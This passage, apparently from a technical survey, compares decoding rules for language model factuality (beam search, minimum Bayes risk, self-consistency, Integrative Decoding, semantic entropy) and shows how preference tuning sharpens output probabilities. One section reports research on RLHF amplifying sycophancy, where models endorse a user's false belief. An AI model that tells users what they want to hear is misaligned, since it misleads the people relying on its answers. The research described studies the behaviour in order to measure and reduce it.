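Size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-J has twice as many parameters as LLaMA and a much larger gap. LLaMA and DeepSeek had also gone through reinforcement learning, which may have concentrated their probability on fewer outputs. BART and GPT-J had trained on summaries from these collections, including XSum's unsupported details, while LLaMA and DeepSeek only followed an instruction to summarise. The table cannot separate these causes. The gap was also small outside summarisation in *MemoReason* (2026), where the instruction-tuned model OLMo-3-7B answered 69.7% of factual questions correctly at temperature zero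 and 68.8% at temperature 1.

These are averages, and beam search does not produce the more faithful summary for every article. An earlier method trained models to prefer the beam search summary in each pair, on the assumption that it was more faithful. When Ye and colleagues applied this method to pairs of beam and greedy summaries from BART on XSum, the model's AlignScore fell from 61.9 to 36.3. They attribute the drop to pairs in which the greedy summary was more faithful. When they labeled the pairs with two faithfulness measures and dropped those on which the measures disagreed, the score rose to 86.1.

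All these figures depend on automatic judges. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) reports signs that superficial cues influence such judges. This could distort small differences, like the 0.7 points between beam search and greedy decoding for LLaMA on TL;DR. The much larger gaps between sampling and these two methods are more reliable, particularly because the human ratings from 2023 show differences in the same direction.

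### When the summariser is uncertain

Beam search can still make some errors more likely. *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister, 2022) suggests how this could happen in summaries. When the next word is uncertain, a summarisation model may assign high probability to words that were common in its training data, regardless of the article's content, and a mode-seeking rule then selects those words.

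They tested the first part of this idea on 500 human-written XSum summaries in which annotators had marked every unsupported passage. On average, the model's next-token entropy was higher at the first token of an unsupported passage than at supported tokens. This links uncertainty to unsupported content, but people wrote these passages, and a detail missing from the article is naturally hard to predict. The experiment did not directly measure whether the model falls back on common words, so that part remains a hypothesis.

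Their remedy changes the score only where the entropy H reaches a threshold τ. At those points, the score of a token becomes

log p(token | article, summary so far) − λ × log p(token | summary so far)

The second probability comes from a separate language model that does not see the article. The subtraction penalises words that would be likely in any summary, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Holtzman and colleagues proposed a similar correction for competing wordings.

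The changes were small and mixed. With BART, one automatic measure of factuality rose from 0.126 to 0.128 and another fell from 0.232 to 0.227. With a smaller model, the first rose from 0.155 to 0.167 and the second fell from 0.221 to 0.193. Van der Poel and colleagues trust the first measure more because its developers trained it for XSum, but they had no human ratings to check either measure against.

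One of the paper's examples shows the risk of penalising common words. The article being summarised reports that a drunk driver hit and killed an off-duty police support officer on a motorbike. Ordinary beam search with the smaller model produces a stock sentence about a driver jailed for causing a man's death by careless driving. With the penalty, the summary is more specific but wrongly describes the driver crashing into a car and a couple dying.

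## Choosing the answer on which samples agree (from 2020)

The rules compared so far each return one text without checking it against others the model could have written. A model that invents a date will often invent a different one on the next attempt, but it should repeat a date it has learned. A decoding rule can use this by drawing several samples and returning the one that agrees best with the rest.

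### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

MBR decoding does this. It began in speech recognition and statistical translation, and Eikema and Aziz applied it to samples from neural translation models in 2020, as an alternative to searching for the mode. The "risk" is an output's expected error. Minimising it is the same as maximising expected similarity, or utility:

h* = argmax over h of Σ p(y | x) × u(h, y)

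Here x is the input, h is a candidate output, the sum runs over every possible output y, and u(h, y) measures how similar h and y are. Nobody can compute that sum for a real model, so in practice one draws n samples, chooses a utility function, and scores each sample by its average utility against the whole set:

score(h) = (1/n) × [u(h, y₁) + … + u(h, yₙ)]

The sample with the highest score is the output. Suppose a model writes five one-sentence biographies of the same person, and the utility of two sentences is the share of three details on which they agree:

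| Sample | Birthplace | Birth year | Profession | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Leeds | 1950 | chemist | 0.47 |
| B | Leeds | 1952 | physicist | 0.53 |
| C | York | 1950 | physicist | 0.53 |
| D | Leeds | 1950 | physicist | 0.67 |
| E | Hull | 1961 | physicist | 0.40 |

All five sentences differ, so counting identical texts would give a five-way tie. MBR returns D, which has the most common value for every detail. If the model had not produced D, MBR would have returned B or C, each of which contains a detail that no other sample supports.

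The method requires n generations and about n² comparisons, so 100 samples need about 10,000 comparisons. These are quick if the utility counts shared words but slow if it runs another neural network. For short answers, probability-weighted beam candidates can estimate average similarity better than samples do. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that ten beam candidates give a more accurate estimate than ten samples whenever the beam covers more than about 84% of the probability. In their test, 22.7% of trivia questions met that condition.

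The choice of utility function strongly affects MBR's output. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, translated German into French. MBR's translations averaged 18.0 tokens with a utility that penalises extra material and 20.9 with one that penalises omissions, compared with 20.2 for the human translations.

A utility can also fail to penalize factual errors. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 finding by Amrhein and Sennrich that MBR with COMET, a trained measure of translation quality, increased errors in names and numbers because COMET is not sensitive enough to them. If a utility treats "born in 1961" and "born in 1962" as nearly identical, getting the year wrong barely lowers a sample's score.

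According to *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* (2023), the formula should ideally use the probabilities of human-written outputs, and the model's own probabilities are a substitute. Even a perfect version of MBR would therefore find what people tend to write, and what people tend to write is not always true.

### Summing over reasoning paths

The strictest utility is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, so a candidate's score is its frequency among the samples. MBR then becomes a search for the string-level mode, the output it was meant to avoid. If the utility compares only the final answers, a candidate's score is the share of samples that give the same answer, and the rule becomes self-consistency. Self-consistency returned 1912 in the founding-year example.

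MBR is therefore also mode-seeking, but it looks for the most probable meaning rather than the most probable string. Bertsch and colleagues make a similar point about softer utilities. With a utility based on shared phrases, for example, MBR approximately finds the mode of a distribution over the phrases a text contains.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method for models that write out their reasoning before answering. The probability of an answer a is then a sum over every reasoning path r that could lead to it:

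p(a | x) = Σ p(r, a | x)

Suppose a model's most probable reasoning path has probability 0.10 and ends in the answer 26, while six other paths, each with probability 0.05, end in 18. A search for the most probable text returns 26, but the answer 18 is three times as probable. There are too many paths to list, so Wang and colleagues sample 40 of them, discard the reasoning and choose the most common answer. They expected this to help because a hard problem often has several correct solutions that reach the same answer, while incorrect solutions are less likely to agree.

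Their baseline was greedy decoding with the same prompts. These are the results for PaLM-540B, a large Google model:

| Test | Greedy decoding | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| StrategyQA (combining facts) | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 85.2% | 88.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.0% | 80.7% |

The gain was largest in mathematics and smaller on questions that depend more on knowledge. One would expect this if the method mainly removes slips in reasoning, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recover it by reasoning another way.

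Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its complete text, but accuracy on GSM8K fell to 59.9%, close to the greedy result. Sampling already produces probable texts more often, so weighting the votes counts probability twice. A few highly probable texts then dominate, which is the problem voting was meant to solve. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) instead sharpens the distribution over answers, amplifying those that many plausible paths support.

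A model's confidence in its answer after one reasoning path can't replace voting across several, because the reasoning has nearly settled the answer by then. The uncertainty is about which path the model takes, and a single path can't show that. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) tested this on multiple-choice science questions with Qwen2.5-7B, a small instruction-tuned model. Even when a sample's answer differed from the most common one, the model typically gave the letter it chose at least 700 million times the probability of the next-best letter.

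### Removing outliers from translations and summaries

Müller and Sennrich had already tested whether choosing the sample that agrees most with the others avoids bad translations. They reasoned that a copy of the source sentence, or a fluent translation unrelated to it, can be highly probable but will differ from the other samples. Their baseline was beam search with a beam size of five, not greedy decoding.

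In one experiment, they added untranslated copies of source sentences to the training data. When about 10% of the training examples were copies, around half of beam search outputs were copies, compared with fewer than 10% of MBR outputs. Copies are low-entropy distractors of the kind Yoshida later described, and MBR rarely chooses them because they resemble few of the other samples.

In another experiment, they trained a German–English model on medical texts and tested it on four other kinds of text, including law and film subtitles. They counted a translation as a hallucination if it shared almost no character sequences with the human translation. MBR produced fewer hallucinations than beam search, and its translations were better overall in two of the four domains. On text similar to the training data, it did not beat beam search. Choosing by agreement therefore reduced gross failures,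 but this measure could not detect smaller errors, such as one wrong date in a fluent translation.

*Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (Malon and Zhu, 2024) applies the idea to longer texts one sentence at a time. Its method, Sample & Select, draws five versions of the next sentence. For each word in a version, it counts how many of the five contain that word, and the version's score is the average of these counts. It keeps the highest-scoring version and draws five continuations of it. Unlike MBR on complete texts, this can combine good sentences from different samples.

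They tested summaries of 175 articles each from CNN/DM and XSum, with greedy decoding among the baselines. The table shows scores from SummaC, an automatic measure of whether the article supports the summary, where higher is better:

| Model and collection | Greedy | Beam of five | Sample & Select |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13 billion), CNN/DM | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.619 |
| Llama 2 (13 billion), XSum | 0.356 | 0.386 | 0.522 |
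| Mistral (7 billion), CNN/DM | 0.423 | 0.447 | 0.505 |
| Mistral (7 billion), XSum | 0.413 | 0.420 | 0.474 |

The gains are much smaller on a second automatic measure, which checks whether questions get the same answers from the summary as from the article. By that measure, beam search beat Sample & Select in three of the four cases, and on XSum with Mistral even greedy decoding scored slightly higher than Sample & Select, at 0.575 against 0.559.

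Human raters checked Llama 2 summaries of 50 articles, but they compared Sample & Select only with beam search and two other sampling methods, not with greedy decoding. On CNN/DM, they found no error in 74.7% of sentences from Sample & Select and 69.0% from beam search. On XSum, the figures were 74.1% and 73.9%. Unsupported statements became rarer on both collections, but contradictions on XSum rose from 0.8% to 2.5%. The ratings therefore support a modest gain over beam search only on CNN/DM.

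### Integrative Decoding

Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrative Decoding*, write a new answer instead of selecting an existing one. The model first samples k responses r₁ to rₖ. The method then builds k prompts, each containing the question, one of the responses, and an instruction to answer the question again. The model processes all the prompts in parallel, and the next token of the final answer is the one with the highest summed log-probability:

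next token = argmax over v of Σ log p(v | question, rⱼ, question, answer so far)

Every copy then continues from the same token. A model tends to stay consistent with a response in its prompt, so each copy gives higher probability to tokens that fit its own response. The combined distribution can therefore favour a claim that several responses express in different words. The last stage is greedy decoding on this distribution, which reflects all the samples.

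Greedy decoding on the original question was the main baseline. Cheng and colleagues tested six instruction-tuned or chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, on lists of five achievements of a computer scientist, and on LongFact, which asks for long descriptions of an object. GPT-4 judged the answers, with reference answers or Wikipedia extracts to help on the first two. Each cell gives the greedy result followed by the result for Integrative Decoding:

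| Model | TruthfulQA, truthful | Biographies, correct claims | LongFact, correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 50.7% → 55.9% | 16.2% → 17.3% | 88.1% → 89.0% |
| Llama 3 | 53.4% → 63.4% | 26.6% → 42.0% | 90.0% → 92.2% |
| Mistral | 74.9% → 78.8% | 18.6% → 22.6% | 91.2% → 91.8% |
| Qwen2 | 56.3% → 60.0% | 29.1% → 35.5% | 90.0% → 91.7% |
| Gemma 2 | 68.1% → 77.1% | 37.2% → 52.4% | 95.7% → 97.1% |
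| GLM-4 | 58.5% → 65.1% | 28.7% → 36.2% | 87.2% → 89.2% |

The method beat greedy decoding in all 18 comparisons without giving less information. Informativeness on TruthfulQA stayed at 99% or higher, and on LongFact a recall score based on the number of true claims rose by 1.9 to 11.4 points for every model. Several rival methods raised precision only by shortening the answer. One of them, which rewrites the text from what the samples share, lowered Llama 3's recall from 70.7% to 47.3%.

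In one case, Qwen2 listed the achievements of the software engineer David Parnas. With greedy decoding, three of its five claims were false, including one that credited him with a "causality criterion" for dividing up software. The four sampled responses shown also contained errors, but different ones. The combined answer kept recurring themes such as "information hiding", and all five of its claims were correct.

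The gains on TruthfulQA are surprising, because a misconception that dominates the model's distribution should also dominate its samples. Part of the gains may come from letting the model answer again after reading an earlier attempt, but probably not all, since accuracy on the biographies kept rising with the number of samples. Many of these models' false answers to TruthfulQA seem less firmly fixed than the benchmark's design suggests.

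The improvement requires much more time. With four samples, Integrative Decoding took about 11 times as long per token as greedy decoding. A simpler method, Universal Self-Consistency, puts all the samples into one prompt and asks the model to pick the most consistent. It took nine times as long as greedy decoding and lowered Llama 2's truthfulness from 50.7% to 46.3%. Cheng and colleagues found that the model tended to pick whichever response came first.

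### HUMBR and business documents

Fang, Nawrocki and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucination in Enterprise AI Workflows via Hybrid Utility Minimum Bayes Risk*, applied MBR to legal and regulatory work at Meta. Their method, HUMBR, combines two kinds of similarity:

u(a, b) = α × similarity in meaning + (1 − α) × overlap in wording

A neural network measures the similarity in meaning, and the second term uses the longest sequence of words that the two texts share. With α at about 0.6, meaning counts for more than shared wording, but changes to precise legal terms still lower the score. If the best candidate scores below a threshold, the system can flag the question instead of answering it.

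For the public benchmarks, they switched the threshold off and pooled eight candidates per question, four from Llama-3.3-70B and four from Gemini-2.0-Flash.

| Method | TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | Legal classification, accuracy | Applying legal rules, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 69.5% | 35.1% | 44.4% |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 76.5% | 39.2% | 49.3% |
| HUMBR | 80.3% | 54.2% | 53.5% |
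| Best candidate, chosen with the reference answer | 81.5% | 69.7% | 59.0% |

HUMBR beats greedy decoding by 9.1 to 19.1 points. But HUMBR chooses from two models' answers, while greedy decoding uses one model at a time, so some of the lead could come from the second model rather than from the selection rule. Universal Self-Consistency is a fairer baseline in this respect, and HUMBR beats it by 3.8 points on TruthfulQA.

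In the company's workflow, four models each wrote four interpretations of a regulation, at temperatures from 0 to 0.75, and HUMBR chose one of the 16 as a draft for a human expert. Legal experts who did not know the source of each draft preferred HUMBR's choice to a human-written draft in 30 of 37 comparisons, and to the one chosen by Universal Self-Consistency in 17 of 19. The test did not compare HUMBR with greedy decoding.

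HUMBR's drafts contradicted the source in 2.5% of cases, compared with 4.7% for the human drafts. But they included references that the source did not state in 25.2% of cases, about twice the human rate of 12.4%. Many of these were numbers that the models had calculated from the text. If several models make the same inference, selecting for agreement makes it more likely to appear in the final draft, whether or not the user wanted it.

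### Whether agreement signals truth

All these methods depend on wrong answers being more scattered than right ones. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) shows how much this matters, using a pool of 20 responses to one question, of which 8 are correct. Voting selects the most common answer among nine randomly chosen responses. If the 12 wrong responses all give the same answer, the vote is right 20.5% of the time. If they all give different answers, it is right 97.8% of the time. The number of correct samples alone therefore can't predict how well voting will work.

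Semantic entropy turns the same premise into a warning signal. Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal presented it in the journal *Nature* in 2024 as a way to detect hallucinations. One samples several responses to a question and groups those with the same meaning, treating two as equivalent if each implies the other. If group c holds a share P(c) of the probability, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ P(c) × log P(c)

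Semantic entropy is 0 when ten samples share one meaning, 0.69 when they split evenly between two, and 2.30 when all ten differ in meaning. Unlike ordinary entropy, it doesn't count "Paris" and "It's Paris" as disagreement. High semantic entropy suggests that the model is guessing. A system can use it to decide when to abstain, but the method doesn't choose an answer.

A long text has no single meaning by which to group samples, so *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) checks one fact at a time. It turns each name, date or number in the text into a question and compares the model's new answer with the original. In the paper's example, a model writes that Argentina won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. When asked for the years, it replaces 2006 with 2022, which exposes the error.

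Checking whether samples agree cannot catch an error that the model repeats every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. They count an error as self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and all 15 answers sampled at temperature 0.5 match its meaning.

In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions, errors that varied between samples became much rarer as models grew, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of larger models' errors, and voting does not remove them.

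Tan and colleagues then measured how well semantic entropy separates wrong answers from right ones. Their score is the probability that a random wrong answer has higher entropy than a random right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Across four models and two datasets, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The low scores on self-consistent errors follow almost from the definition, since the researchers selected these errors for having no disagreement to detect.

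Classifiers that read the model's internal activations provide a more informative test because they don't depend on agreement between samples. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, such a classifier scored 0.92 on errors that varied between samples and 0.79 on errors the model repeated, so repeated false answers were harder to distinguish from true ones even using the activations.

### Voting on hard questions

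Drawing more samples makes self-consistency more likely to choose the model's most probable answer. When that answer is false, more samples can't improve accuracy, although the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples.

Bahuguna measured how often this happens on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Two small instruction-tuned models answered each question at least 64 times at temperature 0.7. The baseline was a single sample, not greedy decoding.

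| Model | Accuracy of one sample | Accuracy of 64 votes | Questions on which voting lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% |

Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on most questions, but it raised average accuracy because the gains on the other questions were larger. When the right answer is modestly more common than any other, voting can make it nearly certain to be chosen, but when a false answer is the most common, voting removes the occasional right answer that a single sample would give. The largest gain on any question was 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama, and the largest losses were 47 and 46 points.

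Voting was therefore still the better choice for anyone who wanted the best average score, though it makes the remaining errors look reliable. When Qwen's samples agreed most strongly, their shared answer was right only 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right only 28.6% of the time, less often than when its samples agreed least. Bahuguna also tested a version that voted only when the first few samples disagreed, but it did no better than always voting.

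GPQA is an unfavourable test for voting because wrong answers can be spread across only three options and both models were close to guessing. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) similarly finds that voting helps on easy questions and is neutral or harmful on hard ones. This follows partly from the paper's definition of a hard question as one that few samples answer correctly, since the correct answer to such a question is rarely the most common one.

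### Asking more than one model

If one model repeats an error in every sample, another model may not. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore added a second classifier, which takes as input a different model's activations while that model processes the answer. This raised the score on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions.

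Fang and colleagues calculate how correlated errors affect voting among models. In their example, four models give four samples each, each sample has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the system fails if at least 70% of the samples are wrong. They put the chance of failure at about one in 100 million if all errors are independent, but at one in 10,000 if samples from the same model have a correlation of 0.5. Extra samples from one model soon stop helping, so adding a different model is more useful.

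Their calculation still treats the models as independent. Models trained on mostly the same web pages may share a misconception, which would make the real risk higher. The 9.6% figure suggests that shared errors are uncommon, but it comes from one pair of models, and the overlap could be larger on questions written to invite misconceptions.

Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, get several models from the same training data. Training normally produces one set of weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, although many other sets would fit the data about as well. If those alternatives disagree about an output, the data did not settle the matter. Daheim and colleagues therefore average over the possible weights θ:

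h* = argmax over h of Σ E[p(y | x, θ)] × u(h, y)

where E is the average over θ. In practice they use four models. The cheap version estimates during one training run how far each weight can vary, then draws four sets of weights from that range. The expensive version trains four models separately. One can pool all the samples and compare every pair, or score the candidates against each model's samples separately and add up the results. With 20 samples per model, pooling takes 6,400 comparisons and the separate method 1,600.

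The baseline was MBR with one model, so the results don't show a gain over greedy decoding. On XSum summaries from a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a single model trained in the usual way had an automatic factuality score of 27.5. The lower-compute version did not improve on this, scoring 26.1 with pooling and 27.5 with separate scoring. Four separately trained models scored 27.4 with pooling and 32.9 with separate scoring. For translation, a measure of whether the output keeps the meaning of the source rose by less than two points in every version.

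The gains were larger when the models' outputs differed more, which fits the idea that independent errors cancel out. If so, combining models may not correct a falsehood that is repeated in their training data, because separately trained models will probably all learn it.

Daheim and colleagues also used expected utility to decide when to abstain. If even the best translation had little in common with the other candidates, the system left the sentence for someone else to translate, which raised the average quality of the rest. This worked with samples from a single model, and better with several models. It failed completely with beam search candidates from a single model. Beam candidates tend to be close variants of one another, so their agreement is weak evidence of the model's confidence.

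Votes can also be weighted using evidence from outside the model. Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk*, describe a version of MBR that multiplies each vote by a score from a reward model, a separate model trained to judge responses. Two votes with a score of 0.9 each then beat three with a score of 0.2 each. A correct minority answer can therefore win, but only if the reward model scores it high enough above the others. Drawing more samples from the same model would not achieve this. The researchers tested their methods on mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A reward model that has learned common misconceptions would give extra weight to wrong answers.

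## Preference tuning changes which output is most probable (from 2022)

Reward models can weight votes between finished answers, but developers also use them in training to change the language model's output probabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they will prefer, and further training makes high-reward responses more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same goal but fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. The model that enters preference tuning, here called the starting model, has usually had supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example responses.

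### The tuned distribution

If training only maximised reward, the best solution would put all the probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and argue that it is unavoidable under that objective. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

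average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If π(y) is the tuned model's probability for output y, π₀(y) the starting model's, and r(y) the reward, the objective is

Σ π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

−β × Σ π(y) × log(π(y) / [π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)])

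Let Z be the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all outputs. Dividing by Z turns these terms into probabilities, and it changes the objective only by a constant. What remains is −β times a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best tuned distribution is therefore

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

For any two outputs a and b, Z cancels:

π(a) / π(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b)) / β)

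Two outputs with the same reward keep the ratio they started with, while a small β greatly magnifies any difference in reward.

The reward comes from raters' choices, usually through the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If a share p of raters prefers a to b, the model sets the difference in reward to log(p / (1 − p)). Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, combine the two steps and show that tuning raises the raters' preferences to the power 1/β. Suppose two answers start out equally probable, 60% of raters prefer the first, and β is 0.1. The first answer ends up (0.6/0.4)¹⁰ ≈ 58 times as probable as the second, with 98% of their combined probability. An 80/20 split makes it about a million times as probable. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, and values below 0.1 make these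 gaps larger.

Real training only approximates this optimum, because the comparisons are limited and the optimisation is imperfect, but the formula shows what developers are aiming for. It contains no term for truth, so when two answers differ only in whether they are true, tuning favours the true one only if the raters do. A sample from the tuned model is right 98% of the time if the 60% were right, and 2% of the time if they were wrong.

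Answers usually differ in form as well. In the founding-year example, suppose the raters don't know the year. They prefer a full sentence to any shorter reply that names a year by 60 to 40, and they prefer such a reply to a blank or "I don't know" by 90 to 10. For simplicity, the nineteen scattered errors count as shorter replies. With β at 0.1, the probabilities change as follows:

| Complete output | Before tuning | After tuning |
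|---|---|---|
| "It was founded in 1912" | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| "It was founded in 1921" | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| "1921" | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| "1912" | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| "In 1912" | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Nineteen others, combined | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| (empty) | 0.20 | almost 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0.05 | almost 0 |

The string-level mode was empty and is now a full, true sentence, much as fine-tuning on complete responses had made empty modes rarer in Alpaca and Guanaco. Greedy decoding used to return "1921" and now returns the same sentence, which also matches the answer-level mode.

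The tuned model's most probable output is true only because the starting model favoured 1912 by three to one among full sentences, and tuning did not change that ratio. If those two probabilities had been reversed, tuning on the same raters' preferences would have made a false sentence the most probable output, with 70% of the probability.

Tuning on the raters' preferences also eliminated "I don't know". If they had preferred it 60 to 40, even over a full sentence, its probability would have risen from 0.05 to 0.94. Preference tuning can therefore make abstention either the most probable output or very rare.

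### Sharpening the majority, and the cost in calibration

Turning a 60/40 split into 98% may be desirable if the split comes from random mistakes. Suppose each rater independently picks the true answer 60% of the time. A model that reproduced the split would be wrong in 40% of its samples, while the tuned model would be wrong in 2%. Slocum and colleagues make this point about a widely used set of comparisons in which raters disagree 37% of the time, probably in large part through random error. Favouring the majority then works like a vote among raters, and it has the same weakness as voting among samples, because if most raters share a misconception, the tuned model will state it almost every time.

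Sharpening also makes the model's probabilities a poor guide to its accuracy. If raters split 60/40 and the majority is right on 80% of questions, the tuned model gives its answers 98% probability but is right only 80% of the time. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report is the best-known early account of a model losing calibration after this kind of training.

Slocum and colleagues measured the calibration of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model before and after DPO, using the probabilities it gave to the letters A to D on multiple-choice questions. Calibration was significantly worse after DPO, both on TruthfulQA and on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The starting model had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison isolates the effect of DPO.

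Their remedy, Soft Preference Learning, has separate settings for staying close to the starting model and for keeping outputs varied. In theory, the result is the DPO distribution flattened by a temperature applied to complete texts, the reverse of the sharpening that Karan and Du studied. Flattening leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged, so the string-level mode stays the same even as calibration improves. A whole-text temperature can therefore correct overconfidence but not a false mode. In practice, models trained at slightly raised temperatures were better calibrated and more accurate than the DPO model.

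A more varied model isn't always more useful. Slocum and colleagues also tried both methods on school mathematics problems, counting a problem as solved if any sample was correct:

| Problems | Samples | DPO | Soft Preference Learning, temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 34.2% | 24.3% |
| Easy | 128 | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Hard | 1 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Hard | 128 | 48.8% | 58.3% |

Concentrating probability on fewer outputs helps a user who wants one answer to an easy problem, but it reduces the variety that helps a user with a hard problem who can make many attempts and recognise the correct one.

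Probabilities that are too high can still be useful if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*, measured this in three preference-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their score is 100 if ranking outputs by confidence also ranks them by quality, and it can be negative if worse outputs get more confidence. With greedy decoding, the probability of the complete output scored 63 for Llama 2 Chat and 65 for Zephyr on trivia questions, but only 21 for an RLHF version of Llama 3. On programming tasks, all three scores were negative, from −11 to −31. Abstaining when the probability is low could therefore work well for one tuned model on trivia and fail for the same model on code.

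### When raters reward agreement

Raters may also prefer a false answer because it agrees with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the prompt conveys. They use the tuned-distribution formula to prove that tuning makes sycophancy more frequent on a given prompt exactly when the starting model's agreeing responses have a higher average exp(r/β) than its correcting ones.

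This amounts to comparing average rewards when the penalty is strong, but when it is weak, a few agreeing responses with extremely high rewards can dominate the average. Tuning can then increase sycophancy even if corrections receive higher rewards on the whole.

The size of the effect depends on how likely the starting model is to give the correct answer. Suppose a user wrongly says that the company was founded in 1921, and 60% of raters prefer a reply that agrees. With β at 0.1, a starting model that agrees 20% of the time will agree about 94% of the time after tuning, while one that agrees only 1% of the time will agree about 37% of the time. Greedy decoding would then always give the false reply in the first case and never in the second.

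Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction by adding a user's mistaken belief to questions from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and similar tests. For each question they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

The researchers then sampled several responses from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before. The 30 to 40% figure is a less certain estimate of what happens in training, because the researchers instructed the model to agree or to correct, and spontaneous responses could score differently.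 By their figures, though, the correction received the higher reward on most prompts.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might reward agreement because they like a supportive reply or because they share the false belief in the prompt. They conjecture that shared beliefs have the strongest effect when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. Their proposed correction subtracts just enough reward from agreeing responses to keep sycophancy at its original level. They prove that this correction changes the tuned model as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. It also needs a reliable way to detect agreement.

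### A trade-off with the starting model's probability

Taking logarithms of the tuned-distribution formula gives

log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) combine this with the idea of typical sets, which explains why 100 tosses of a biased coin almost never come up all heads. In a large collection of samples from the tuned model, the average of log π(y) is almost certain to be close to a fixed value, so the average of log π₀(y) + r(y)/β must be too. If one such collection has a higher average reward than another, its texts must be less probable on average under the starting model.

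For example, suppose two texts are equally probable under the tuned model, but the first is 58 times as probable as the second under the starting model. With β at 0.1, the second text's reward must be higher by the margin that corresponds to a 60/40 preference.

The trade-off involves the starting model's probability, not the tuned model's. The tuned model's mode is the output that maximizes log π₀(y) + r(y)/β, so it can score well on both terms. The result is therefore not an argument against greedy decoding from a tuned model.

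Tan, Valvoda and colleagues tested the prediction on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained with RLHF for helpfulness. They generated responses under 25 combinations of sampling rule and temperature, then resampled many large collections of responses from each combination. Across collections, the correlation between average reward and average log-probability under the starting model was −0.93. Across individual responses, the rank correlation was +0.38, so more probable responses tended to earn higher rewards. This reversal between individual responses and collections is an example of Simpson's paradox.

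The figure of −0.93 was calculated from 50,000 data points, but they come from only 25 settings, so it mostly reflects differences between those settings. Higher temperatures gave collections with higher reward and lower probability under the starting model. Since the reward measured helpfulness, the experiment doesn't show whether those responses were more accurate.

### Decoding rules differ less after tuning

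If tuning concentrates probability on fewer outputs, the choice of decoding rule should matter less. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs*, compared 14 rules on the base model Llama 2 7B and its chat version, choosing the best settings for each rule on each test. The table gives the scores of the worst and best rules:

| Test | Base model | Chat model |
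|---|---|---|
| MBPP (programming) | 7.8–21.2% | 16.0–21.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8.0–17.7% | 22.1–28.8% |
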